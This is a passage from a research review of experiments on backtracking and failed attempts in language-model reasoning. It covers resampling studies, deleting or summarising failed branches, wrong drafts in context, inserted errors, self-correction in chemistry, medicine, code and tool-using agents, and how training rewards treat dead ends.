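Resampling seems to give the opposite result from the blocking experiments. In Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*,

 the sentences with the most effect on the final answer were those that set out a plan and those that expressed uncertainty or reconsidered earlier work, a category that includes backtracking. Sentences that carried out calculations had less effect, although they were the most common kind.

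The researchers used a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces and ten competition problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect trace, with 144 sentences on average. They ran 100 continuations from just before each sentence and 100 from just after it, then compared the two sets of final answers. Of the continuations from before a sentence, they counted only those that replaced it with a sentence of different meaning, because a paraphrase doesn't test whether the original sentence matters.

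This is a cleaner test than banning words, because the model writes all of the replacement text itself and isn't forced to write something it normally wouldn't. But it compares the sentence with whatever else the model might have written there. If the model would usually backtrack a few sentences later anyway, the original backtrack will look unimportant even when the correction is essential.

The measure of importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of answers, which is larger when they differ more but doesn't show whether the right answer became more or less likely. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of giving the right answer and a 50% chance of giving one particular wrong answer. A backtrack that raises the chance of the right answer to 80% and one that lowers it to 20% both score 0.22. A high average for uncertainty sentences could therefore come from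 helpful backtracks, harmful ones or a mixture of both.

Bogdan and colleagues' choice of sentences also explains much of the apparent conflict with the blocking studies. They left out everything after the point where the model had settled on an answer, which they defined as giving the same answer in more than 98% of continuations. This excluded most of the repeated checking that NoWait and confidence steering cut. They also chose problems on which the model was close to undecided, where any sentence can change the outcome more. Both sets of findings can hold if backtracking influences the answer mainly before the model has settled on one.

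One of their traces contains a correction that clearly helped. The problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counts four binary digits for each of the five digits, which gives 20, and its chance of ending with the right answer falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. At sentence 13, it starts converting the number to decimal as a check, and that chance rises sharply. The model gets 419,430, which needs 19 binary digits. It later finds that 20 was wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary, with no leading zero to count.

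Forcing the model to answer immediately after sentence 13 would have missed this, because the model had not yet done the calculation. The example shows that changing method can correct an error in a trace, but it is only one case, and Bogdan and colleagues say they did not formally examine error correction. Their method could measure error correction across many traces if they replaced the divergence with the signed change in accuracy and averaged it over the sentences where the model backtracks.

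## What does a failed attempt left in the context do to the reasoning that follows?

To test whether failed attempts left in a model's context help or harm its later reasoning, researchers have deleted them, added them or replaced them with short notes, and compared how well the model continued. Experiments that block or force backtracking don't measure this effect.

### The failed-step fraction

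Much of the evidence that failed attempts do harm comes from *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, a study led by researchers at Meta. They sampled 16 traces per question from each of ten reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The questions were 300 American competition problems from the HARP collection and the science questions in GPQA Diamond.

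They measured the length of each trace and its review ratio, the share of the text that rereads, checks or undoes earlier work without making progress. For the failed-step fraction, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet draw each trace as a graph, with one node per step and an arrow wherever one step used another, and mark each step as successful or failed. A trace of 16 steps with four in abandoned branches has a failed-step fraction of 0.25. A step counts as failed only if the model gave up on that line of work, so a trace can consist entirely of successful steps and still end in a wrong answer.

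To control for question difficulty, the researchers compared traces that answered the same question. They subtracted the question's average from each trace's measurements and correctness score, then correlated what was left. In most models, shorter traces and traces with less review were more often correct. Claude was an exception in mathematics, where more review was correlated with higher accuracy. A lower failed-step fraction was correlated with higher accuracy in all ten models and both sets of questions. The depth of the first failed step had little or no correlation with accuracy.

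Like other comparisons of finished traces, this doesn't show that the failed steps caused the wrong answers.

The researchers then sampled 64 traces for each AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond question and took the answer from the trace with the lowest failed-step fraction. On the AIME, this improved accuracy by roughly 5–13% over a random choice, and it was generally better than choosing the shortest trace or the one with the least review. They present this as causal evidence, but they only selected traces and didn't change them, so the selected traces could have been more accurate for some other reason. The test does show that the measure helps to pick answers, although it did not include the obvious alternative, a majority vote over the same 64 traces.

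### Deleting the failed branch

A second experiment in the same study changed the traces. The researchers took 80 wrong traces from R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120b on HARP problems, and had Claude mark where the failed branches began. The model that produced each trace then continued it eight times from just after a failed branch, eight times from just before the branch, and eight times from just before the branch with a short summary of it added. The table shows how often the continuations reached the right answer.

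| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Replaced by a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the failed branch raised success by 8 to 14 points. The researchers conclude that failed branches bias later reasoning even after the model has backtracked.

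However, every trace they edited had ended in a wrong answer, and this alone could make deleting a branch appear to help. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success when it starts a branch. Half the time the branch raises that chance to 80%, and half the time it lowers it to 20%, so branches make no difference on average. Among the traces that end wrong, though, four in five went through a branch that lowered the chance. Continuing those wrong traces from the end of the branch succeeds 32% of the time, while continuing from before it succeeds 50% of the time, so deletion appears to raise success by 18 points. In the traces that ended right, deleting the branch would lower success from 68% to 50%.

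The experiment therefore needed a matching set of correct traces that contained failed branches. It also needed a test that deleted equally long passages of sound reasoning from the wrong traces. If those deletions raised success just as much, the gain would come from returning to an earlier point rather than from removing the failed text in particular.

The table contains a hint about this second possibility. R1's success rate rose slightly, from 20.9% to 23.8%, between the end of the first failed branch and the start of the last one, and gpt-oss-120b's hardly changed. If success fell steadily throughout traces that end wrong, it should have fallen over that stretch too, so the losses may be concentrated in the failed branches. The comparison is rough because in a trace with only one failed branch, that branch is both the first and the last.

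It is also unclear how much of the harm came after the model had abandoned the branch. The "kept" version stops at the end of the failed steps, so the model may have continued the bad approach in some continuations. That would be a failure to abandon a bad approach, which is a different problem from an abandoned approach harming later reasoning.

The summaries allow a cleaner comparison, because the model starts from the same point with or without one. Replacing a failed branch with a summary did slightly worse than deleting it in three cases, which suggests that knowing what had failed didn't help the model avoid it. For gpt-oss-120b's first failed branch, the summary did 7 points worse than deletion, and success was barely higher than with the whole branch left in place. Even a short description of a failure can apparently do harm, at least when the failure comes from a trace that ended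 in a wrong answer.

### Wrong drafts in the prompt

Researchers can add a wrong attempt to the context themselves, so they don't have to select traces by how they ended. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models problems with one or two wrong draft solutions, and told them to verify each draft before writing their own solution. (This is Yun Cheng's group at Princeton, not the Cheng and colleagues who studied confidence directions.) The drafts came from three of the stronger open-weight models on each task. The researchers kept only problems on which those models had given at least two right and two wrong answers.

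The table shows accuracy on three of the eight tasks with no draft, one wrong draft and two wrong drafts. HMMT is an American mathematics tournament. The group tested the commercial models only on competition mathematics.

| Model | HMMT 2025 | GPQA Diamond | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% → 99% → 98% | | |
| GPT-5 | 91% → 85% → 86% | | |
| Nemotron-32B | 80% → 65% → 65% | 67% → 49% → 37% | 80% → 57% → 52% |
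| gpt-oss-120b | 61% → 49% → 49% | 58% → 36% → 32% | 77% → 57% → 57% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 59% → 21% → 25% | 47% → 17% → 13% | 78% → 42% → 39% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50% → 37% → 41% | 58% → 34% → 23% | 78% → 43% → 25% |

Cheng and colleagues put the typical loss at 10–20%. That range roughly fits most of the open-weight models in mathematics, but many of the losses on other tasks were larger. The commercial models lost much less. GPT-5 lost at most about 6 points on each of the four mathematics sets, but each set had only 10 to 21 problems, so its true loss is uncertain.

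The Game of 24 results are striking because one line of arithmetic is enough to show that a draft is wrong. To measure how similar two attempts were, the researchers wrote each expression as a tree, with numbers at the leaves and operations at the branch points, and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into the other. The models' new solutions were closer in structure to a wrong draft when that draft was in the context than when it wasn't. The second attempt was therefore not independent of the first, although the simple model of retries assumes it is. The similarity isn't bad in itself, since a right expression may differ from a wrong one by a single operation.

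Even when the model was explicitly told that the draft was wrong and warned not to copy it, its accuracy on most tasks remained well below its accuracy without a draft.

The researchers also looked separately at cases where the model had judged the draft to be wrong. The Nemotron models partly recovered, and sometimes did better than with no draft, but gpt-oss-20b still did much worse than without one. On the HMMT 2025 problems, it scored 59% without a draft, 21% with a wrong one, and 34% when it had correctly rejected the wrong one. Models are probably better at rejecting wrong drafts on problems they find easier, so this comparison may understate the remaining loss.

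When gpt-oss-20b repeatedly revised its own previous answer, its accuracy gradually fell, while a majority vote over independent attempts steadily improved.

However, a draft in the prompt is a complete solution with a stated answer, and the instructions direct the model's attention to it, whereas a dead end in a trace is often unfinished and the model has already abandoned it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that failed branches in long traces may have a similar effect, but they leave that question to future work.

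### Attempts to undo the damage

The same group tried two ways of cleaning up a draft before the model used it. In one, the model revised the draft. In the other, it first planned a strategy without the draft, then kept only the draft's steps that seemed right and useful for that strategy. On GPQA Diamond, gpt-oss-120b scored 36% with raw drafts, 47% with revised ones and 55% with filtered ones, compared with 58% with no draft. Qwen3-32B scored 34% with raw drafts, only 27% with revised ones and 58% with filtered ones, the same as with no draft.

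Filtering did not always work so well. On a test of code reasoning, Qwen3-32B scored 63% with filtered drafts and 76% without any. Both methods also at least double the computation needed for an answer, and the extra computation could be used for another independent attempt instead. In a few cases filtering beat using no draft, most clearly for Nemotron-32B on HMMT 2025, where accuracy rose from 80% to 92%.

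The researchers also trained gpt-oss-20b to start from scratch after rejecting a draft. They built 40,000 examples in which the model finds a draft wrong and writes a solution that never refers to it, and another 40,000 in which it finds a draft right and reuses the answer. After this training, accuracy with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on the AIME 2024 problems, but only by 2 to 7 points on the other three mathematics sets. On all four sets, it remained lower than accuracy without a draft. The model also became worse at using correct drafts. This would be a serious drawback if the same training were applied to backtracking, because a failed attempt often contains steps worth keeping.

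### Errors inserted into a sound trace

Models seem far more robust when the error appears in the middle of their own correct reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine open-weight models at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through a correct trace. They inserted a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, the opening of an unrelated piece of reasoning, random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. They also tried two harmless changes: a correct step written by another model and a paraphrase of the trace so far. Each model then continued each altered trace eight times.

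A model counted as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations were right. By that standard, most models recovered almost perfectly in mathematics, and the results in science and logic were similar. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was the weakest. In a further test, models were given up to five wrong steps and could reason after each one. The two strongest models kept their accuracy above 99%.

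Recovery took extra text. After a wrong step, traces grew by 9–32% in eight of the nine models. The ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about five times as much after almost any change, even a correct step, so its extra text was not a response to errors. A paragraph from Wikipedia lengthened every model's traces by at least 53%, more than a wrong step did.

von Recum and colleagues argue that expressions of doubt help models recover. Such expressions normally appeared in about 15% of sentences. They became more common straight after an interruption and returned to their usual level within about five sentences. The paraphrase removed much of the doubt, reducing it to about 7% of sentences, and lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. But the paraphrase rewrote the entire trace up to that point, while the other changes affected a single step, so the loss could have other causes.

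The group also tested the effect of doubt directly by adding "Wait" after each interruption on the logic problems. Adding it after unrelated reasoning inserted early in the trace raised the models' recovery rate by 20.5 percentage points. The gain was less than one point after a wrong step, presumably because the models already noticed most of these errors without it.

Recovery depended much more on the model that continued the trace than on the one that had started it. After an interruption, QwQ-32B recovered on 97–99% of problems, even when the 1.5-billion-parameter model had started the trace. The smaller model recovered on only 65–68%, including on traces that QwQ-32B had started.

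### Repairs that never appear in the trace

A model can also reach the right answer without correcting the error in writing. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning and let the models continue. In 55–78% of cases on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, three models trained on R1's traces carried the mistake through to a wrong conclusion in the trace but still gave the right final answer. They corrected the mistake in writing in fewer than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B did so much more often, in 43% of cases on GSM8K and 82% on MATH-500.

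The silent repairs still occurred when the researchers hid the question and, in a separate test, when they made the answer begin with a phrase that referred back to the reasoning. These results are evidence against the obvious explanation that the models ignored the trace and solved the problem again while writing the answer. The first test is not conclusive, because the reasoning may have restated enough of the question for the model to solve it again.

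Phan and colleagues also found a direction in the models' activations that distinguishes correct answers given after corrupted reasoning from ordinary correct answers. Adding this direction made models better at detecting mistakes, and subtracting it made them worse.

The same models rarely corrected their own errors. When R1-8B answered unaltered GSM8K questions, 17.5% of its traces reached a wrong conclusion, and about one in nine of those led to a correct final answer. That share was below one in ten for every other combination of model and dataset.

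### How both results can be true

The studies used problems of very different difficulty. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that all nine models, including the smallest, had solved. *Contextual Drag* used problems that fairly strong models sometimes got wrong, and the deletion experiment used traces that had failed.

The same effect on a model's odds of success can look trivial on easy problems and severe on hard ones. Suppose a wrong attempt in the context divides those odds by three. The model's success rate would then fall from 99% to 97% on an easy problem and from 50% to 25% on a harder one.

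The scoring makes the difference look larger still. If the chance that a continuation is right fell from 99% to 80% on every problem, the model would still get at least five of eight continuations right on about 94% of problems. A majority-based score can therefore stay high while individual continuations become much less reliable.

The errors also differed. An inserted slip usually conflicts with the sound reasoning around it, and the model probably wouldn't have made it. A natural error is more likely to come from a misunderstanding that also affects the check and the next attempt. Other models wrote some of the drafts in *Contextual Drag*, but each draft was a complete argument for a wrong answer, with no correct work alongside to contradict it. Having less sound reasoning to return to would also explain why early interruptions did more harm.

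None of these studies separates the effect of the kind of error from the effect of the problem's difficulty. Even Phan and colleagues' comparison of inserted and natural errors mixes the two, because models make most of their own mistakes on problems they find hard. A better experiment would insert a wrong step from one of a model's failed traces into a successful trace on the same question, then compare its effect with that of an error of similar size that the model would not have made.

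Backtracking matters most on hard problems, where the model reaches dead ends on its own. The deletion experiment and *Contextual Drag* match those conditions more closely than the insertion tests do, so high recovery rates after inserted errors are not a good reason to assume that a model's own dead ends are harmless.

### Keeping the lesson and dropping the text

If a failed attempt is misleading but contains a useful lesson, a program could replace it with a short note. Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, built a system called Pyligent that can do this. The model writes one step at a time, and it can also issue an instruction to return to an earlier step and give a reason. There are three ways to handle the context afterwards:

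| Mode | What happens to the context |
|---|---|
| Reset | The program deletes everything after the step to which the model returns. |
| Preserve | The model's instruction to go back stays in the context. |
| Traced | The program deletes the failed branch and adds a note with the reason for the failure, the first step of the branch and the step where it went wrong. |

After a reset, the model returns to the same text that led it into the dead end, with nothing to stop it from making the same choice again. On small 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, models trained and run with the notes did notably better than models without them. However, the training with notes also included extra examples of how to continue after a note, which may account for some of the gain. The experiment supports keeping a note over keeping nothing, but it didn't compare the notes with leaving the entire failed branch in the context.

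In the deletion experiment, by contrast, including a summary was never better than including nothing. This may be because a failure rules out much more in Sudoku than in a competition problem. A Sudoku cell has at most four possible digits. If three are equally likely and one turns out to be wrong, the chance of choosing correctly next time rises from a third to a half. One failed approach to a competition problem leaves many others untried, and the failed one may have been sound but badly executed.

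Beresnev and colleagues also compared their full system with a model trained on correct solutions alone. Their system's accuracy was 82% compared with 65% on Sudoku puzzles of mixed difficulty, and 50% compared with 29% on Blocksworld, a planning task about stacking blocks. Backtracking accounted for only part of this improvement. In Blocksworld, the problems that their system solved and the other model didn't made up about 25% of the test set, but only a little over a tenth of those solutions involved a backtrack, which is about 3 percentage points of accuracy. The varied steps that the model saw in training may have helped more than the ability to recover from mistakes.

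Removing old reasoning can also let a model drop a wrong answer without helping it find the right one. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) studied rebus puzzles, in which pictures, letters and their arrangement stand for a word or phrase. Depending on the model, between a third and two thirds of the traces that explicitly mentioned a conflict contained no effective revision afterwards.

One experiment tested whether the earlier reasoning was interfering by restarting two Qwen models from points where the model had noticed a conflict but still favoured a wrong answer. The model saw either its earlier reasoning or only the puzzle and a standard statement of the evidence and the conflict. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

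| Model and context | Kept the wrong answer | Reached the right answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus, reasoning kept | 34 of 60 | 6 | 20 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus, reasoning removed | 15 of 60 | 11 | 34 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, reasoning kept | 21 of 44 | 5 | 18 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, reasoning removed | 4 of 44 | 7 | 33 |

Without their earlier reasoning, the models were much less likely to keep the wrong answer, but they usually did not find the right one. One model solved only five more puzzles and the other only two more, so the increase could be due to chance.

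Guo and colleagues also included a control that the deletion experiment lacked. They removed the reasoning at 53 points where the model's current answer was right, and this caused the models to make more errors. Deleting earlier reasoning after every conflict would therefore discard some useful reasoning. Guo and colleagues describe these tests as exploratory, and removing the reasoning also meant adding the standard statement, so the conditions differed in more than one way.

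In a further test, the models continued three times from each point and then chose among the results. Qwen 3.7 Plus found the right answer to 16 of the 60 puzzles without its earlier reasoning, compared with 8 with it. But it then chose the right answer for only 10 of those 16 puzzles, compared with 7 of the 8, which cut the advantage from 8 puzzles to 3.

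## Do the findings hold outside mathematics and puzzles?

Most of the experiments so far used problems where a model can check its own work, for example by redoing the arithmetic in a Countdown solution or substituting a root back into an equation. A chemist predicting the product of a reaction on paper has no such check, and a doctor choosing between two diagnoses may have to wait for more evidence. Under the simple model of error detection, backtracking should help less on problems like these, or not at all.

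Outside mathematics and puzzles, a question may have many acceptable answers, so a second answer that differs from the first isn't necessarily a correction. A rejected hypothesis can also be part of the result. For example, if a doctor rules out a heart attack, that finding belongs in the patient's notes. The failed-step fraction might still count the work behind it as a dead end, which complicates any attempt to reward or penalise failed steps in training.

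Code and software tools do provide a check, but it comes from outside the model, as a test result or an error message when a program fails. The result could help the model decide whether to try again, and the message may help it decide what to change. A model that reconsiders without this feedback has only its own judgement for both decisions.

### Predicting chemical reactions

Aneesh and colleagues trained a chemistry model on Kimi K3's traces, which largely removed backtracking phrases from the model's reasoning. They then tested whether prompting the model to reconsider would help, using 5,000 reactions and eight answers per reaction in each condition.

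Telling the model to consider at least two possible products raised the rate of backtracking phrases from 0.27 to 0.66 per 1,000 tokens, but accuracy stayed at about 29%, and the share of traces in which the model moved from one written molecular structure to another stayed at about 8%. The researchers warn that their phrase count is a surface measure, which they have not checked against human labels. The phrases they counted include "instead of" and "rather than", which are common in ordinary chemical prose.

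Asking the model to think at length increased its reasoning from 488 to 651 tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. At that stage of training, the drop came from answers that the scoring program couldn't read as molecules. Accuracy among readable answers was about a point higher, so the overall drop is weak evidence that longer reasoning made the model's chemistry worse.

In another test, the researchers showed the model its own answer with a comment that did not depend on whether the answer was right. The table shows how the fully trained model responded, alongside a fresh attempt at the same question.

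| Second attempt | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempt, earlier answer not shown | 25.1% | 17.4% |
| Neutral request to review | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| Suggestion that there may be an issue | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| Statement that the answer is wrong | 32.3% | 6.4% |

Aneesh and colleagues emphasise the correct answers that the model spoiled, and conclude that it treats criticism as an instruction to change its answer rather than as evidence. The results for wrong answers matter more for backtracking. When the model was correctly told that its answer was wrong, it found the right one 6.4% of the time, compared with 17.4% when it started afresh. It saw only its earlier answer, so a wrong answer in the context seems to interfere with the next attempt even without the reasoning behind it. This fits the losses from wrong drafts in *Contextual Drag*.

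The results are weaker evidence about models that backtrack habitually, because this model learned from traces that rarely backtracked. Some questions also lack information that the model could not supply by reconsidering. For example, 450 of the 457 test reactions classed as reductions list no reagent.

### Medical examination questions

Unaided review had similar but smaller effects on medical questions. In *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answer multiple-choice questions step by step, then review their reasoning up to ten times. The review ended as soon as the model marked its work satisfactory. The questions came from MedQA, which uses American medical examinations, HeadQA, which uses Spanish ones, and PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts.

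| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 87.8% → 88.8% | 74.8% → 76.0% |
| HeadQA | 244 | 91.4% → 90.6% | 79.1% → 79.1% |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 70.8% → 69.0% | 71.6% → 69.6% |

These are net changes of at most 15 questions, and GPT-4o's net loss on HeadQA is two questions. The gains on MedQA are slightly smaller than those Kang and colleagues found from reflection in mathematics, and the losses on PubMedQA are about as large. Review probably made little difference on any of the three datasets.

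Accuracy usually leveled off after a few rounds. The stopping rule explains much of this, because GPT-4o accepted more than 85% of its first answers on every benchmark and most questions were no longer being revised by the later rounds. The plateau therefore doesn't conflict with the decline that Ghosal and colleagues saw when they forced a model to continue. However, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are not reasoning models, so these results provide little evidence about backtracking within a trace.

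### Writing new test questions

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) gave eight models a task with many acceptable answers and firm rules. The models had to produce questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents, not 10. The models were not allowed to copy or lightly vary existing test questions. They invented questions in half of the sessions and looked for suitable trick questions from other sources in the other half.

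Each tested model had eight sessions of four questions. Three language models judged the results, and a question failed if any one of them rejected the result. The tested model then learned which questions had failed, wrote an explanation and advice for itself, and tried again. The average pass rate rose from 23% to 44%.

Most of that gain could come from simply having another attempt. If each failed question had the same 23% chance the second time, the pass rate would reach about 41% (0.23 + 0.77 × 0.23). The same calculation for the two versions of the task gives:

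| Task | First attempt | Expected from a second try alone | Observed after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invent questions | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| Find existing trick questions | 29% | 49% | 60% |

The expected figures are probably a little high, because failed questions come disproportionately from the models and prompts that do worst. Even so, reflection seems to have helped when the models were looking for existing material, but little or not at all when they had to invent it. Retrying without any written advice did about as well as two of the three styles of reflection. The third, a written explanation of the failure, did better on average, but the difference was not significant in six of the eight models.

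When a second attempt failed, it failed in the same way as before 85.4% of the time. Chance alone would produce 74.7%, because a few kinds of failure were so common. The excess of about 11 points is real but modest evidence of a fixed misunderstanding. In one example, o4-mini proposed a well-known riddle about lily pads, wrongly reasoned that it wasn't already in the test, and then proposed it again on the next attempt.

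Weatherhead and colleagues also report that reasoning models gained no more than other models. Their results for each model support this, since both groups gained about 22 points on average. The judging is a weaker point, because human reviewers and the model judges agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.54).

### Code, where the test result is real

Developers of coding systems often return a failed program to the model with its test output and ask for a repair. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes strong practical results from such loops, but notes that extra attempts, corrected formatting and extra computation can make the feedback look more useful than it is. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) separated some of these effects on 378 short Python tasks. Three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder each had up to eight retries per task, and all conditions used the same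 tests to decide when to stop.

| What the model sees on a retry | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retry | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| The task only | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program, with a notice that it is wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with a request to diagnose the failure first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

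For the smallest model, repair with test output scored 12.2 points higher than no retry but 6.1 points lower than asking again from scratch. Test output gave no measurable gain over the bare notice at any model size.

External feedback was still useful in this experiment, but for its verdict rather than its message. Asking again from scratch also depends on that verdict to identify which answers failed and when to stop. Without tests, there would be no reliable way to choose among a model's eight programs, much as with the clean-trained Countdown model without its perfect checker.

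The failed program appears to have done harm by leading the models to repeat it. When they saw it, 33–68% of their retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2–14% when they didn't. Adding solved examples from other tasks had no detectable effect, so longer prompts alone don't explain the loss. Verma found the same pattern in two DeepSeek-Coder models. The loss was largest for the models with the weakest first attempts and nearly absent in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, so we can't tell from these results whether a much stronger coding model would gain from the message.

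*Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), another experiment on small code models, found test output more useful. Showing a model only the failed code worked less well than asking it to start over. Adding facts from running the code worked as well as starting over, but no better.

*Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) studied models that write programs to control robots. On 252 failures, the models recovered in 89.7% of cases with concise feedback, about 70% with blind retries, and 25.0% when they reflected on the failure and repaired the program. But feedback written for a different kind of failure worked about as well in the main evaluation, so the gain over blind retries probably came from general guidance about the task rather than from diagnosing the particular mistake. The reflection condition changed both the instruction and whether the model saw its old code, so the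 cause of its poor result is unclear.

Accurate feedback should help most when a model can fix an error but can't find it. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) cites work by Tyen and colleagues in which models often failed to locate errors that they could correct once someone pointed them out. Short functions may not test this well, since they are easy to rewrite from scratch. Starting again in a large codebase discards far more good work, so repair would be the better choice under the simple model of retries, but Verma's experiment can't show whether that is true.

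### Agents that act through tools

An agent repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that coding agents' failed runs tend to be 12.6–82.5% longer than their successful ones. As in mathematics, task difficulty confounds this comparison. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) also found longer failed runs for all 19 agents it examined, but when it compared agents on the same 416 tasks, the successful runs were longer. That comparison is confounded too, because the agents that succeed are also the more capable ones. Agents that spent a larger share of their steps on validation succeeded more often, but this is only a correlation.

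Experiments on the agent's history are more informative. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured how likely six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, were to choose a tool call before and after they saw it fail. When the models had four possible calls, the average probability of choosing the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54 once the history included the failure and its error message.

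To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't reveal whether the call had worked. The effect was still 83% as large, so the models were mostly copying earlier text, not misreading the error. The tendency to copy was weaker in larger models of the same family. When the models always chose their most probable next token, the three SmolLM2 models repeated the failed call exactly in 27–43% of cases, while the other three did so in 3% or fewer. Gumaan made the failed calls by altering correct ones, so they may not match the models' own mistakes.

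Gumaan then compared ways to handle the failed call. Telling the model not to repeat the call didn't reduce repetition. Replacing the call with a short description, such as a note that an argument was badly formatted, removed 76% of the effect. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repetition 2.6 times as common and left task success unchanged.

That last result differs from Verma's, where hiding the failed program was the best policy for small models. Verma's models sampled at random, so the same prompt could produce a new program, whereas Gumaan's always chose the most probable token, so restoring the old context reproduced the old mistake. Verma had the same problem in early tests and switched to random sampling because of it. To avoid repeating a mistake, a clean restart therefore needs either randomness or a note about what failed. The same applies to the reset mode in Beresnev and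 colleagues' Sudoku system.

There is much less evidence for larger agents. Gumaan describes a 2026 analysis by Yang (not the Yang of the Countdown experiments) of attempts to fix real software bugs. Yang fitted a model to the outcomes and estimated that the error rate was about seven times as high when a failed attempt stayed in the context. Yang did not test this by editing the histories.

*ToolAnchor* (Weiting Liu, Bi and colleagues, 2026) edited the histories of 100 failed runs of a search agent on each of two benchmarks. A stronger model replaced one decision in each run, and the agent carried on from there. When the agent continued from the original context instead, it succeeded on 4% of text searches and 11% of visual ones. With Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing the replacements, those rates rose to 9% and 23%. This resembles the gain from deleting failed branches in mathematics, but the stronger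 model also supplied a better step, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from removing the bad one.

A program can also use past failures without showing them to the agent. *SWE-Trail* (2026) describes five early attempts to fix a software bug, in all of which the agent made a one-line edit and never tested it. During new attempts, the program checked for that pattern and, when it appeared, had the agent propose eight next actions. The agent fixed the bug in four of the five new attempts. This is a single case, and the extra proposals may have helped more than the record of past failures.

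Other systems shorten agent histories to save money. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (2026) reports that one of them, AgentDiet, cuts input by about 40–60% with similar performance by removing redundant or outdated text. Hiding old tool results works as well as having a model summarise them. These systems remove old text whether or not it came from a failed attempt, so their results show that agents can do without much of their history, but not that the failures in it do harm. To test whether failures do harm in a large agent, researchers would need to remove only the failed actions, keep the error messages, and compare the result with that of removing an equal amount of successful work.

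## Should training reward, ignore or penalise dead ends?

A dead end can rule something out, or it can waste text and mislead the next attempt. Developers who train reasoning models with reinforcement learning need a reward that treats these cases differently. The most promising candidate scores each step by how much it raises the chance of a right answer, even if the model later abandons that approach. Such rewards have improved accuracy in several experiments, but the experiments did not isolate their effect on dead ends.

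### How outcome reward treats a dead end

Outcome reward gives a whole trace one score, so GRPO reinforces any dead ends in a successful trace and discourages any useful steps in a failed one.

Suppose a model must diagnose why a machine has stopped. There are four equally likely causes, and the model may name only one. In one trace, it tests cause A, rules it out, tests A again and then correctly names C. Outcome reward reinforces the repeated test as much as the first. In another trace, the model tests A once, rules it out and then wrongly names B. This test was as useful as the first test in the other trace, but outcome reward discourages it because the guess that followed was unlucky.

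Over many traces, these errors average out. After ruling out A, the model guesses right a third of the time, compared with a quarter if it tests nothing, so the useful test appears more often in successful traces than in failed ones. The second test of A doesn't change the success rate, so on average outcome reward neither encourages nor discourages it. But it takes about 240 traces of each kind for the difference between a third and a quarter to reach two standard errors.

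Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, attribute much of the wasted text in reasoning traces to this weakness. They cut off a 32-billion-parameter R1 model's reasoning at points where it wrote a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", and made it answer immediately. On harder questions, stopping much earlier and taking a majority vote was often more accurate than reasoning for longer with the same compute. However, this model had learned by imitating R1's traces, so this is only indirect evidence about what outcome reward teaches.

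### Correct steps and useful steps

Process supervision usually scores each step on whether it is correct. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) proposed scoring it on whether it makes a correct final answer more likely. The reward is the probability of reaching a correct answer after the step minus the probability before it.

In the machine example, ruling out A raises the chance from 1/4 to 1/3, so the reward for this dead end is 1/12. Testing A again adds no reward. If the developer subtracts 0.02 for the text of each test, the first test scores about 0.06 and the second scores -0.02. The table compares the two kinds of score when C is the true cause, without that deduction.

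| First step after the question, unless stated | Is it correct? | Change in the chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Suppose the cause is A, find a contradiction, rule A out | Unclear, because the supposition is false but the conclusion is true | +1/12 |
| Test A again after ruling it out | Yes | 0 |
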